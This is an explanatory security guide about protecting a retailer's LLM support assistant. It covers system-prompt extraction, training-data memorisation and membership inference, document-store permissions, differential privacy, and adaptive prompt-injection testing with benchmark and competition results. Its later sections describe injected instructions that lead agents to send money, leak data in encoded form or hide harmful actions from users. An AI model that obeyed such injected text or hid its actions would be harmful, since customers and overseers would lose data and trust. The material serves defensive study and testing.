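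Watermarks and fingerprints can help show that copying happened, but they do not prevent it. They also do not help if a competitor keeps the copy for internal use, where nobody else can test it. Laboratory results for these methods warrant caution, because Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they evaluate attacks on them.

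### What contract terms add

Providers' terms of service often forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. Breaking the terms gives a provider grounds to close an account, but Sokhansanj argues that US law offers little further protection against distillation itself. An AI system cannot be an author, so copyright does not generally cover its answers. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers.

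Sokhansanj accepted that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described campaigns to extract it, so that part of his analysis needs revisiting.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* (2021), breaking a provider's terms of service is generally not enough by itself to violate computer-fraud law, but a distiller who uses false accounts to return after a ban could be violating it. The retailer's terms can also forbid automated collection of the assistant's replies, which would justify closing accounts but would not stop a competitor abroad.

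### Limits for the support assistant

The retailer has less to lose than a model developer, and its chat already requires a login. It could allow each customer 50 replies a day, a limit few customers would reach. A competitor that wanted 20,000 replies would need 400 days with one account but only four days with 100 accounts, so the retailer should also count replies across accounts that share payment details or a delivery address. When a group exceeds its limit, the software can offer a human agent instead of closing the accounts, since some customers share a household or an office.

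The retailer should also buy access directly from the provider or an authorised cloud company. Anthropic says some resellers save customers' exchanges and sell them for distillation. It also says Moonshot secretly sent its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. A reseller that saved and sold the retailer's exchanges could expose the assistant's behaviour and the personal details of the retailer's customers. Logging can help the retailer spot unusual traffic on its own service, but it can't show what an intermediary does with the data.

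### Why the system prompt cannot keep a secret

Developers increasingly treat system prompts as intellectual property, according to Zhou and colleagues. Many add a line telling the model never to reveal the prompt, but a user's message can override that instruction like any other. The model also needs the prompt to work, so every request gives an attacker a chance to extract it.

A model can reveal the contents of its system prompt without quoting it. If the prompt requires approval for refunds above 50 dollars, a customer can find the limit by asking about items at different prices. An output filter can search replies for passages from the prompt, or for a random string placed there as a marker. This takes little effort and catches careless copying, but it would miss a paraphrase or translation. Anthropic saw the same weakness when a distiller obtained Claude's hidden reasoning by having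 Claude translate it.

The retailer should therefore write the prompt as if customers could read it, and move anything that must stay secret or must hold:

| In the old prompt | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The password for the order database | A secrets store that only the tool server can read | Anyone who obtained the password could bypass the assistant and its tools |
| "Never discuss another customer's order" | The code that looks up orders | The code can refuse a request whatever the model outputs |
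| The signs of a fraudulent refund claim | The code that reviews claims, out of the model's sight | A customer who knew the signs could avoid them |
| "Be polite and keep replies short" | The prompt | A leak would do no harm |

If the code enforces the access rule, the rule can also stay in the prompt so that the assistant explains refusals properly. A company whose product is mainly a long prompt has a harder problem, because a competitor with the text and access to the same model could reproduce much of the product without distillation. The company can move valuable calculations and data into tools on its own server, which return results without exposing how they work, but the prompt's wording will remain easy to copy.

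## Protecting training data and stored documents from extraction and membership inference

The retailer can write a system prompt that would do no harm if leaked, but it has less control over the personal details in its 20,000 support tickets or the internal notes among its 50,000 documents. Fine-tuning on the tickets changed the model's parameters, so the model itself can leak details from the tickets. The documents stay outside the model until a search retrieves them, so ordinary software can still control who sees them.

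### Why models memorise some records

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in the training text. For a common sentence such as "my kettle arrived cracked", the model can improve by learning how customers usually write. But no general pattern predicts one customer's street address, so the model can improve only by storing something about that address. This memorisation makes training-data extraction possible.

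Models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Zhou and colleagues report that memorisation grows log-linearly with model size and the number of copies of a text, so each tenfold increase in copies adds roughly the same amount. During pre-training, a model usually processes a web page once or a few times among trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, and support tickets tend to repeat text by quoting earlier messages. If an address appears in five messages of one thread and the provider trains for three passes, the model processes it 15 times.

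*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation in Google's Gemma models by giving each model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way had memorised a detectable amount, though newer models had memorised less than older ones. Training a model as an assistant does not remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues cite an older attack that made ChatGPT output training data at about 150 times its normal rate.

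### How membership inference works

Membership inference compares how well a model fits a record with how well it would fit the record without having trained on it. The attacker estimates the second quantity with a reference model that never saw the record. A simple score for a record x is

s(x) = log p(x | target model) − log p(x | reference model)

A ticket containing only "Where is my order?" gets a high probability from both models, so its score is close to zero. A long, unusual complaint that gets a high probability only from the target model was probably in the training set.

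The strongest membership inference attacks train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target resembles. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that needs less compute because its only reference is the public base model. The attack examines the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Training on a record raises the probability of the correct token even at many of these positions. The attack sums the increases in the correct tokens' log-probability relative to the base model (P) and the decreases (N), then calculates P / N. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training set.

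An attacker also has to choose how high a score must be before it counts as evidence. Suppose she tests 10,000 people's complaints, of which 100 were in the training set:

| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members found | False accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 50% | 10% | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| Strict threshold | 10% | 0.1% | 10 | About 10 | About 50% |

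The loose threshold finds more members, but the attacker can have little confidence in any single result. The strict threshold exposes ten people with much greater confidence. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. The area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a serious risk to a few people.

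### Whether these attacks work on LLMs

Early results conflicted. *ReCaLL* (Xie, Wang et al., 2024) reported state-of-the-art detection of pretraining data on the WikiMIA benchmark. But *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) found that attacks on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters barely beat guessing in most settings. The paper attributed this to large training datasets, few passes over the data, and the fuzzy boundary between members and non-members. Two web pages can share so much text that membership in the training set hardly distinguishes them.

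Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that several of the evaluations with positive results, including the one by Xie and colleagues, used a model's training cutoff date to separate members from non-members. An attack could then succeed by recognising newer text, without detecting anything the model had memorised.

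Duan and colleagues left open whether membership inference was hard or their attacks were just weak. Hayes and colleagues tested this by training more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on training sets of up to 50 million examples. Their attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data. For a 140-million-parameter model trained longer, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

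Researchers tested whether detecting a record through membership inference meant that an attacker could also extract it. Of the 1,000 records with the highest membership inference scores, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. An attacker would have needed over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these 713 records. A company therefore has to test for extraction and membership inference separately, because the result of one test is a poor guide to the result of the other.

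The attacks by Hayes and colleagues are too expensive for most attackers, who would also need similar training data, so the risk to pretraining data looks modest. But their largest model had only about a billion parameters, so the risk for much larger models is less certain.

Fine-tuned models are far more exposed. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on news articles, either by changing all the parameters or with LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the base model's parameters alone. These are the shares of training records their attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

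| Model | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 98.1% | 4.3% |

LoRA helped greatly here, but the benefit depends on the data. On a different set of news articles, the attack identified 46.7% of the records in a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.6% on the first set. Ilić and colleagues also tested only one LoRA configuration. In a smaller test on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the detection rate at 1% false positives rose from 54.1% after one training pass to 90.2% after three.

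The attack needs the probability of every token in the record, which the retailer's chat window does not show. The provider, or anyone with a stolen key to an API that returns log-probabilities, could run it more easily.

Attacks on document stores need fewer queries. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes a way to test whether an application has a certain document by asking about 30 natural-sounding questions that it can answer only if it does. Testing one document costs less than two cents, and simple detectors flagged earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as this one. The retailer's limit of 50 replies a day, chosen to slow a competitor copying the assistant, would allow this attack in one afternoon. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*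 (2026) describes related attacks that still work when the attacker has only a paraphrase of the text.

### Removing data the model does not need

A model cannot memorise a record that it never trained on, so the retailer should first decide what fine-tuning has to teach. The assistant needs to learn the tone of a good reply and how staff handle a damaged kettle, but not which customer owned it. Returns policies change, so they belong in the document store, where staff can update them quickly.

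The retailer should then remove repeated text, starting with the quoted messages at the bottom of each email, and replace identifiers with labels such as "customer name". It can find identifiers better than general software for detecting personal details, which has to infer what counts as a name. The retailer already has each customer's name, address, phone number and order numbers in her account, so it can search her tickets for exactly those.

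Some identifying details will remain in the tickets. If they contain 40,000 identifiers and the software finds 99% of them, it will miss 400. A sentence about a customer's illness or her neighbour's burglary may also identify her without naming her. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues note in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) that removing duplicates and identifiers makes memorisation less likely but does not guarantee that it won't happen.

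These researchers, all at Microsoft, propose a strict rule instead: give a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document in its training set. Suppose a company has salary files that only managers can read and a handbook that everyone can read. It could fine-tune a model on the handbook alone and give it to all staff, or fine-tune one on both and give it only to managers. Adding documents tends to reduce the number of people who can use the model. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product searches for a combination that includes many documents and many people.

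Under this rule, the retailer could train its chat model only on text that any customer may read. This excludes raw tickets, because customers may not read each other's complaints. Carefully cleaned tickets come close to meeting the rule, and example conversations that staff write from scratch meet it fully.

### Read permissions on the document store

The retailer has already limited who can write to its document store. It also needs to limit what each person can read through the assistant, and it can enforce this limit exactly by having the search return only passages that the customer may read. She can then extract every one of them without learning anything forbidden. The 30-question attack on internal notes also fails, because the assistant answers as if the notes did not exist.

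Defences that leave forbidden documents retrievable are much less reliable. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six extraction attacks against four such defences: blocking suspicious questions, requiring a minimum similarity between question and passage, telling the model not to reveal private text, and telling it to summarise. Blocking stopped most questions that openly asked for the stored text but did not stop IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions. IKEA mostly obtained paraphrases, which can still reveal a secret.

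The similarity requirement also helped against one attack but not another. With it, the share of retrieved passages that were new to the attacker fell from 60.9% to 24.0% for DGEA but rose from 24.5% to 31.3% for IKEA. A stricter setting stopped nearly all the attacks but also made the search miss many passages that honest users needed. Other work, cited in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), found that using summaries halved extraction, while reordering the search results hardly helped.

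A permission check should be ordinary code, not another model. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter that uses language models to enforce users' roles, and reports 85% accuracy on a synthetic test. At that rate, 150 of every 1,000 decisions would be wrong. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) favours finer rules that also depend on the purpose of a question and the sensitivity of the text. Such rules could usefully withhold more text, but they should never release a passage that the permission check has blocked.

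The access check has to run before the model receives the passages, and whether it runs before or after the search affects the quality of the results. Suppose customers may read 20% of the passages in a shared index. If the software retrieves the ten best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, about two will remain on average. Retrieving 50 would leave about ten, but the software would discard the other 40. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes this problem and also explains that a separate index for every combination of roles takes too much memory. The retailer has only two main groups, customers and staff, so it can keep internal notes in a separate index that the customer chat cannot search.

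As with orders, code should fetch only the logged-in customer's past tickets. The assistant then has the details of an earlier complaint without being trained on them.

A reply can also have several readers. Bhatt and colleagues consider a case where Alice uses an assistant to answer Bob's email. If the search uses only Alice's permissions, hidden instructions in Bob's email can make the assistant put her confidential information in the reply, encoded so that she does not notice it when she checks the draft. When the retailer's staff use an assistant to draft replies to customers, the search should therefore return only what both the employee and the customer may read.

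The vector store also needs protection from people who bypass the assistant. Attackers can turn embeddings back into text close to the original. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can read the documents, and notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. The retailer should require a login, encrypt backups and delete a document's embeddings along with the document. Text can still leak by other routes, such as a cache that the provider shares between customers.

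Some methods protect stored documents by adding noise to answers or replacing private documents with synthetic ones. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several and notes that such controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. These methods make the most sense when users need to learn from records that none of them may read.

### Auditing a model with planted records

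Even after cleaning the tickets, the retailer doesn't know how much the model memorised. To measure this, it can invent tickets, add a random selection of them to the training set and test whether it can tell from the trained model which ones were added. Choosing them at random avoids the date problem that spoiled earlier evaluations.

The retailer could write a program that generates 10,100 fake tickets with random names and codes, and add 100 of them to the real tickets before fine-tuning. It would then score all 10,100 by membership inference and set the threshold so that only ten of the 10,000 unused tickets exceed it, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 30 of the 100 planted tickets also exceed the threshold, the true-positive rate is 30%. It is worth having many unused tickets because they only require more queries, and with only 100 the retailer could not measure a false-positive rate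 below 1%.

If the provider returns no log-probabilities, the retailer can test for extraction instead by giving the model the beginning of a planted ticket and checking whether it completes the ticket's random eight-digit code. A single random guess would be right one time in 100 million, so one correct completion is strong evidence of memorisation. The retailer could also plant some tickets once, some five times and some 20 times to measure how quickly repetition raises the risk.

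An audit can prove that a model leaks but not that it is safe. Ilić and colleagues warn that weak attacks can greatly underestimate leakage. Their attack found 66.3% of the records in one model, compared with 17.5% for the previous best attack. The retailer should therefore repeat the audit when researchers publish a stronger attack.

Planted text can also reveal extraction from a document store. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* proposes CanaryRAG, which uses planted markers to warn of extraction while the model generates an answer.

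### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that D contains one extra record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

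A small ε means that the two training sets produce almost the same range of models. δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails, and it must be far below one divided by the number of records. With 20,000 tickets and a δ of 1/20,000, a procedure that published each ticket in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition but publish one ticket on average.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker examines the model and decides whether a certain ticket was in the training set. Let S be the set of all models that would make her answer "yes". If the ticket was there, the probability of a "yes" is P[M(D) ∈ S], which is her true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is P[M(D′) ∈ S], her false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

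TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and with δ small enough to ignore, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

For ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 298%, which does not restrict the true-positive rate. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit, but it still allows a rate of 99.97%.

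The limit holds for any attacker, even one who has the model's parameters and knows every other ticket. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this is more protection than a deployed model needs, since users normally see only its outputs, and that the developer accepts trade-offs to provide it. The objection is fair for the retailer's chat window but weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine.

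A real attack may be much less successful than the differential privacy limit allows. In an audit of privately fine-tuned models, *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports the same measured protection at ε = 8 as at ε = 0.5. The attack's AUC at ε = 8 was 0.515, little better than guessing, but a stronger attack might succeed more at ε = 8 than at ε = 0.5. The guarantee at ε = 0.5 would still hold against it, whereas ε = 8 guarantees almost nothing.

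The limit also lets an auditor check a privacy claim. If the planted tickets give a true-positive rate of 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, e^ε must be at least 300, so ε is at least 5.7. Unless sampling error explains the gap, a provider that claimed ε = 2 for each ticket would have made a mistake.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. The software calculates how each record would change the parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise. No single record can have a large effect, and the noise hides much of the effect it does have.

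### Protecting a customer instead of a ticket

The differential privacy guarantee covers whatever unit the developer treats as one record. If that unit is a ticket, a customer with many tickets gets less protection. Removing a customer's five tickets from the training set takes five steps, each of which can multiply the probabilities by e^ε. For k tickets, the factor can therefore reach e^(kε), and δ grows as well.

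If ε is 2 for each ticket, a customer with five tickets has a total ε of 10. An attacker may be unable to tell whether a particular ticket was in the set, but may easily tell that the customer complained about something. Reducing ε to 0.4 per ticket would bring the customer's total back to 2, but would add much more noise. It is better to treat all of a customer's tickets as one record, or to keep only one ticket from each customer.

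Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training could sample a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. Seven copies of the same sequence could therefore have a combined ε of 14. The guarantee is similarly weaker for a person whose details appear on many web pages, because it protects each sequence and not the person.

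### What differential privacy costs

The researchers detected no memorised text when they tested VaultGemma, but it performs much worse than ordinary models. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B and the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which measured the share of correct claims in encyclopedia articles the models wrote.

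| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, completing a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of its gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe. VaultGemma's lower score on TriviaQA is still to be expected from a method that limits each record's effect, since many facts appear in only a few places.

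Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each pass. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even one that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in total.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy loses less accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 articles, about as many as the retailer has tickets. For new articles about AI, the share of correct claims was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The untuned model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 taught the model little or nothing about these subjects. Knowledge from pretraining was largely unaffected. The retailer wants fine-tuning to teach style more than facts, so it might lose less, but it would have to measure this.

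A small dataset also makes strong privacy difficult, because the same amount of noise distorts the sum of a few records more than the sum of many. Each step of VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 sequences, roughly 26 times the retailer's total number of tickets.

### Why output filters and unlearning are weaker

An output filter can block text that looks like a phone number or matches a known ticket. This helps prevent accidental leaks, but an attacker can get around it by asking for a translation or for one detail at a time. Bhatt and colleagues add that filters cannot detect whether an answer came from training data that the user is not allowed to read. For example, a customer's address is fine in a reply to that customer but is a serious leak in a reply to someone else.

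A filter can also leak information. If it blocks any sentence that appears in the training tickets, an attacker can have the assistant repeat a guessed sentence and see whether it is blocked. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which filtering outputs and removing duplicates leaked information, which invalidated guarantees proven for the model alone. Removing duplicates can have this effect because one ticket may determine whether the software keeps another.

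Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a certain record. Retraining from the original base model without the record achieves this exactly. Faster methods adjust the existing model until it stops producing the text in response to test prompts, but the model may still contain the information. An attacker who has answers from before and after the change can compare them to work out what the developer removed.

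The retailer can use the exact method because its fine-tuning set is small. If a customer asks it to delete her data, it can remove her tickets, fine-tune again from the base model and retire the old version. It also has to delete her tickets from logs, backups and the document store, because changing the model doesn't remove those copies.

### Measures for the support assistant's tickets

The retailer should keep one cleaned ticket per customer in the training set, instead of the five it allowed when guarding against poisoning. If the 20,000 tickets came from 14,000 customers, the training set would still have 14,000 examples. The retailer should also leave out tickets about health, money troubles or other people, and staff can write a few hundred invented conversations to cover those subjects.

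The retailer should then ask the provider to train with LoRA, using the fewest passes that give acceptable replies, and run the audit before any customer uses the model. If the model completes even one planted code, the retailer should look for repeated text in the training data, reduce the number of passes and train again from the base model. It should also keep log-probabilities out of anything customers can access.

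Differential privacy is probably not worth using for cleaned tickets about kettles, and the retailer could not add it to a hosted fine-tuning service without the provider's help. A retailer of medical products has more reason to use it, because a customer's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. But with only 20,000 tickets and an ε of 2 for each customer, the model might learn very little. The medical retailer would do better to leave real tickets out of training and fetch each customer's history from their account when the customer needs it.

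## Testing the controls against attackers who adapt

Planted tickets measure how much the fine-tuned model memorised. The retailer also needs to know whether its permissions, filters and write controls can stop someone trying to get past them. Replaying known attacks will not show this, since Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had stopped nearly all such attacks.

### A procedure for an adaptive test

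1. **State the attacker's access and goal.** The threat list already records the access that each attack needs. The goal should be as specific as "obtain another customer's address", because nobody can score "make the assistant misbehave".
2. **Define success by what happened in the system.** If the attacker wants a refund, the payment log decides. A reply that promises a refund is not a success if no money moved, and a polite refusal is not a failure if it did.
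3. **Measure ordinary usefulness** with the same settings.
4. **Tell the testers how the defence works,** including the system prompt, the tools and the filters. A real attacker can learn much of this by trial and error, but has more time than the testers.
5. **Fix the number of attempts in advance.** Otherwise the team can stop as soon as the figures look good.
6. **Repeat the test after every change** of model, prompt or tool.

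Testing a defence only against a fixed attack can miss both its weaknesses and its effect on the agent's usefulness. Ma and colleagues tested the filter PIGuard on an agent that used DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded, but an adapted attack succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Even a change of settings can justify a new test. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results for the older Opus 4.8 as a coding agent. An automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting and in 17.44% when it did not. On a different benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, more than twice the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

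### Testing the code without the model

Some of the retailer's controls, such as the order lookup, are ordinary code, so testing them does not require an adaptive attacker. A programmer can write the tool calls herself, as if she had already hijacked the model. She can log in as one test customer and request another's order, address a reply to an outsider, or ask for a second refund on the same item.

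Controls enforced in code, without relying on a model or classifier, can be tested directly with requests they should refuse. The code should refuse every time, and any request it allows reveals a bug to fix. Three hundred failed prompt injections would be much weaker evidence about this code, because most of them might never have reached it. The adaptive test can then concentrate on behaviour that depends on the model or a classifier.

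### How AgentDojo scores attacks and usefulness

The AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for the scoring. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment contains data, such as emails or account balances, that the agent's tools can read and change. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The bank's 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks make 144 security cases, and the four environments together make 629.

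Each task comes with a short program that decides whether the agent achieved it, using the agent's output and the state of the environment. The results go into three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
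- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a $40 bill, and the bill contains a hidden instruction to send $500 elsewhere. If the agent makes both payments, the attack succeeds and utility under attack falls. If the hidden instruction instead causes the agent to pay nobody, the targeted attack fails, but utility under attack still falls. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate would miss the unpaid bill.

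A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is not very capable. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

The choice of ordinary tasks also affects the result. When Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended agent running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, they succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user had left the choice of action open, but in 13.9% where the user had specified everything. The retailer's test should therefore include both vague requests, such as "please sort out my order", and precise ones.

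### Where fixed test sets and automated judges go wrong

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run, but the score may not measure security. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote 100 attack prompts, ten for each OWASP category, and asked ten Llama models whether each was safe. A model scored a point for each output that contained the word "unsafe". Since every prompt was an attack, a program that always printed "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

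One model flagged none of the ten prompts that tried to extract a system prompt. Shahin and Alsmadi call it "almost entirely vulnerable" to such leaks, but they did not test whether it would leak a system prompt. The rates are also very rough because each category had only ten prompts. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

Open-source tools can automate much of the work. Garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends known attack prompts to a model and runs detectors on the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building tests, including conversations in which a second model writes each new message in response to the last reply. A run that finds nothing shows only that the detectors caught no successful attack among those tried on the version tested. The retailer would also have to write its own checks for whether a refund left the payment system.

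Some harms, such as an offensive reply, leave no trace in a database, so testers often ask another LLM to judge the text. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Scoring methods can also give different results for borderline cases. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports the verdicts of two judges on the same 14,560 runs of an agent. The judges found similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). Counting both outcomes, attackers influenced the agent in 7.6% of runs according to the first judge and 12.6% according to the second. The retailer should decide before the test whether partial compliance counts.

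### The US tests of January 2025

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the tests still show clearly how much a result depends on the attacker.

According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes then developed new attacks using a sample of the office tasks. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks that the red-teamers had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

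The US team also tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and some succeeded far more often than others. The average is therefore of little use to the retailer, which would care much more about a leaked address than a rude reply.

### A public competition with 464 attackers

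*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each scenario specified the user's request, the place where the attacker could insert text and the harmful action. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an LLM judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it from the user.

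Participants hijacked every model at least once. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so persistence continued to pay. The size of the problem depends heavily on how one counts:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| All models: successes per attempt | 8,648 of 271,588 (3.2%) |
| All models: successes per attack submitted for judging | 8,648 of 67,634 (12.8%) |
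| Claude Opus 4.5: successes per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmful action taken and concealed | 8.5% of attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmful action taken, concealed or not | About 16% of attempts |

The last row is more relevant to the retailer, because a customer's address is exposed whether or not the assistant admits to having sent it. Less obviously, the rate also depends on which attacks are included in the denominator. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. Including attacks on pages the model never opened would have lowered the rate.

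Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A stranger emailing the retailer would know less. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average.

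The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, which is much less resistant, worked against Opus 4.5. A test set collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

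### Developer results for Claude Opus 5

The low attack success rates against Opus 5 in the section on filters come from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks. Participants in a later Gray Swan competition found these attacks in early 2026, months before Anthropic released Opus 5. The researchers chose attacks that worked on many models, so the set is demanding, but nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 5.

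Anthropic also tested the model with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. These are the results for Opus 5 when it reasoned before acting:

| Setting | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None added | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes that inspect tool results | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | None added | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
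| Operating a computer | Probes that inspect tool results | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

Without added safeguards, the success rates per attempt are almost identical in the two settings, but the risks differ. In coding, the attacker eventually got through in about a third of the scenarios. In the computer tests, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

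Shade practised on these same scenarios, an advantage that most real attackers lack. But for the coding tests it had practised against earlier models, so an attacker that practised against Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic was still preparing a live bug bounty for Opus 5 when it published the system card.

Good results in one setting also do not necessarily carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen. The retailer should therefore test email and chat separately.

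Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's tests on a newer model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) explains that most creators of adaptive attackers withhold their code or attacker models to prevent misuse.

### The statistics of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

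P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

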